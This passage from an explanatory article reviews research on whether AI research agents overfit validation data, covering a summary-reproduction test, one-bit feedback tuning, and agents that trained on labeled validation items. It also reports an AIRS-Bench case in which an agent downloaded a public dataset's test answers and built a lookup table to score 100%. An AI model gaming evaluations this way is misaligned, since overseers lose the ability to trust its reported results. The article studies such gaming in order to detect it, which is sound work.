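Bertran and colleagues count a result as a match if it is no more than 5% worse in relative terms, which is lenient for accurate models. If the explorer scores 94%, a reproducer with 89.3% still passes, although it makes nearly twice as many errors. On two datasets, an agent with no summary could probably have passed. Fresh agents without a summary averaged 91.1% on SST-2 and 79.2% on the census data, both within 5% of the best models in a related experiment, which scored 94.3% and 81.9%. The gene-expression data are more convincing because the score was 61.8% without a summary, compared with 74.9% for the best model.

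The formal guarantee is also weak for free text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^160 possible summaries of 32 tokens, and with 5,000 validation items the bound is 19 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose, since real summaries use a small technical vocabulary. The guarantee also applies only to the reproducer's model, so the soundness of the explorer's score has to be inferred from its close match with the reproducer's score.

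Another limitation is that for CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, the validation and held-out data are two halves of a well-known test set. Claude has presumably learned which designs work on CIFAR-10 from papers by researchers who tuned them on that test set. This knowledge would raise both scores, so comparing them can reveal only overfitting by the agent itself. Results on the new test sets that Recht and colleagues built suggest that the earlier researchers' overfitting is small.

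### Tuning with one bit of feedback

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told explorers only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. (The original Ladder also reports a score when a submission improves by enough.) On all eight datasets, these explorers did as well on held-out data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better.

Such an agent learns about the validation data only through yes-or-no answers on whether each attempt beat the best score so far, which makes M easy to count. For the guarantee, Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and at most seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation items, and with δ divided among the seven checkpoints, the bound is 2.4 points for the first improvement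 and 4.7 for the seventh.

A sharper inequality gives narrower intervals for accurate models, such as 2.5 points for the final CIFAR-10 model. Across the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

Blum and Hardt suggested that many developers unknowingly limit themselves to this kind of feedback. The experiment shows that agents lose nothing when they are limited to it. Bertran and colleagues infer that the useful information in validation scores is mostly coarse, because the agent is choosing between strategies with clearly different results. With intervals of 2.5 points either way, the guarantee is also coarse, and two models must be about five points apart before it confirms that one is better.

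### Agents that can see the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the labeled validation items and telling them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". The agents soon trained their models on the validation data. Some fine-tuned on it or mixed it into the training set, and others eventually trained only on that data.

At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score in relative terms. At each of these 38, a fresh agent given a 128-token summary failed to match the validation score, and its results followed the held-out score instead. The agent also failed at six of the other 64 checkpoints. As a test for overfitting, the method therefore detected all 38 cases and gave six false positives.

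It isn't clear how much of this behaviour was due to the instruction. The researchers also used smaller validation sets on five datasets, cutting CIFAR-10's from 5,000 images to 200, and on two of the five they added wrong labels to reward memorisation. It is not surprising that the fresh agent failed to reproduce the gains, since it had no validation data and was told to ignore any advice to use it.

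This test would also miss slight overfitting. Choosing the best of 100 equally good models by their scores on 1,000 items typically inflates an accuracy of 80% by 3.2 points. That is a relative difference of 4%, which is within the 5% that counts as a match.

Still, the contrast between the experiments shows how different tuning is from training on the validation data. In ordinary tuning, the validation labels affect the model only through the agent's choice of strategy. With one-bit feedback, seven improvements in 50 attempts give the agent at most 24 bits of information about the labels. The labels of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images contain about 16,600 bits, and training on them can store much of that in the network's weights. The validation score can then keep rising while the held-out score stalls or falls. A larger validation set makes tuning safer, but it doesn't prevent an agent from training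 on it.

Many agents on MLE-bench could train on their validation data, because they split it from the training data and already have its labels. Retraining the chosen model on all the data before submitting it is often sensible, but its score on the validation examples is then no longer a valid estimate of test performance. AIRA2 prevents agents from training on the validation data by hiding its labels.

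Hiding labels doesn't help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. After reading the agent's code, they judged only six of these results to be clean. On a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the public dataset, including the test answers, and built a table to look them up, though nobody had told it to cheat. It scored 100%, while the best published result was 78%.
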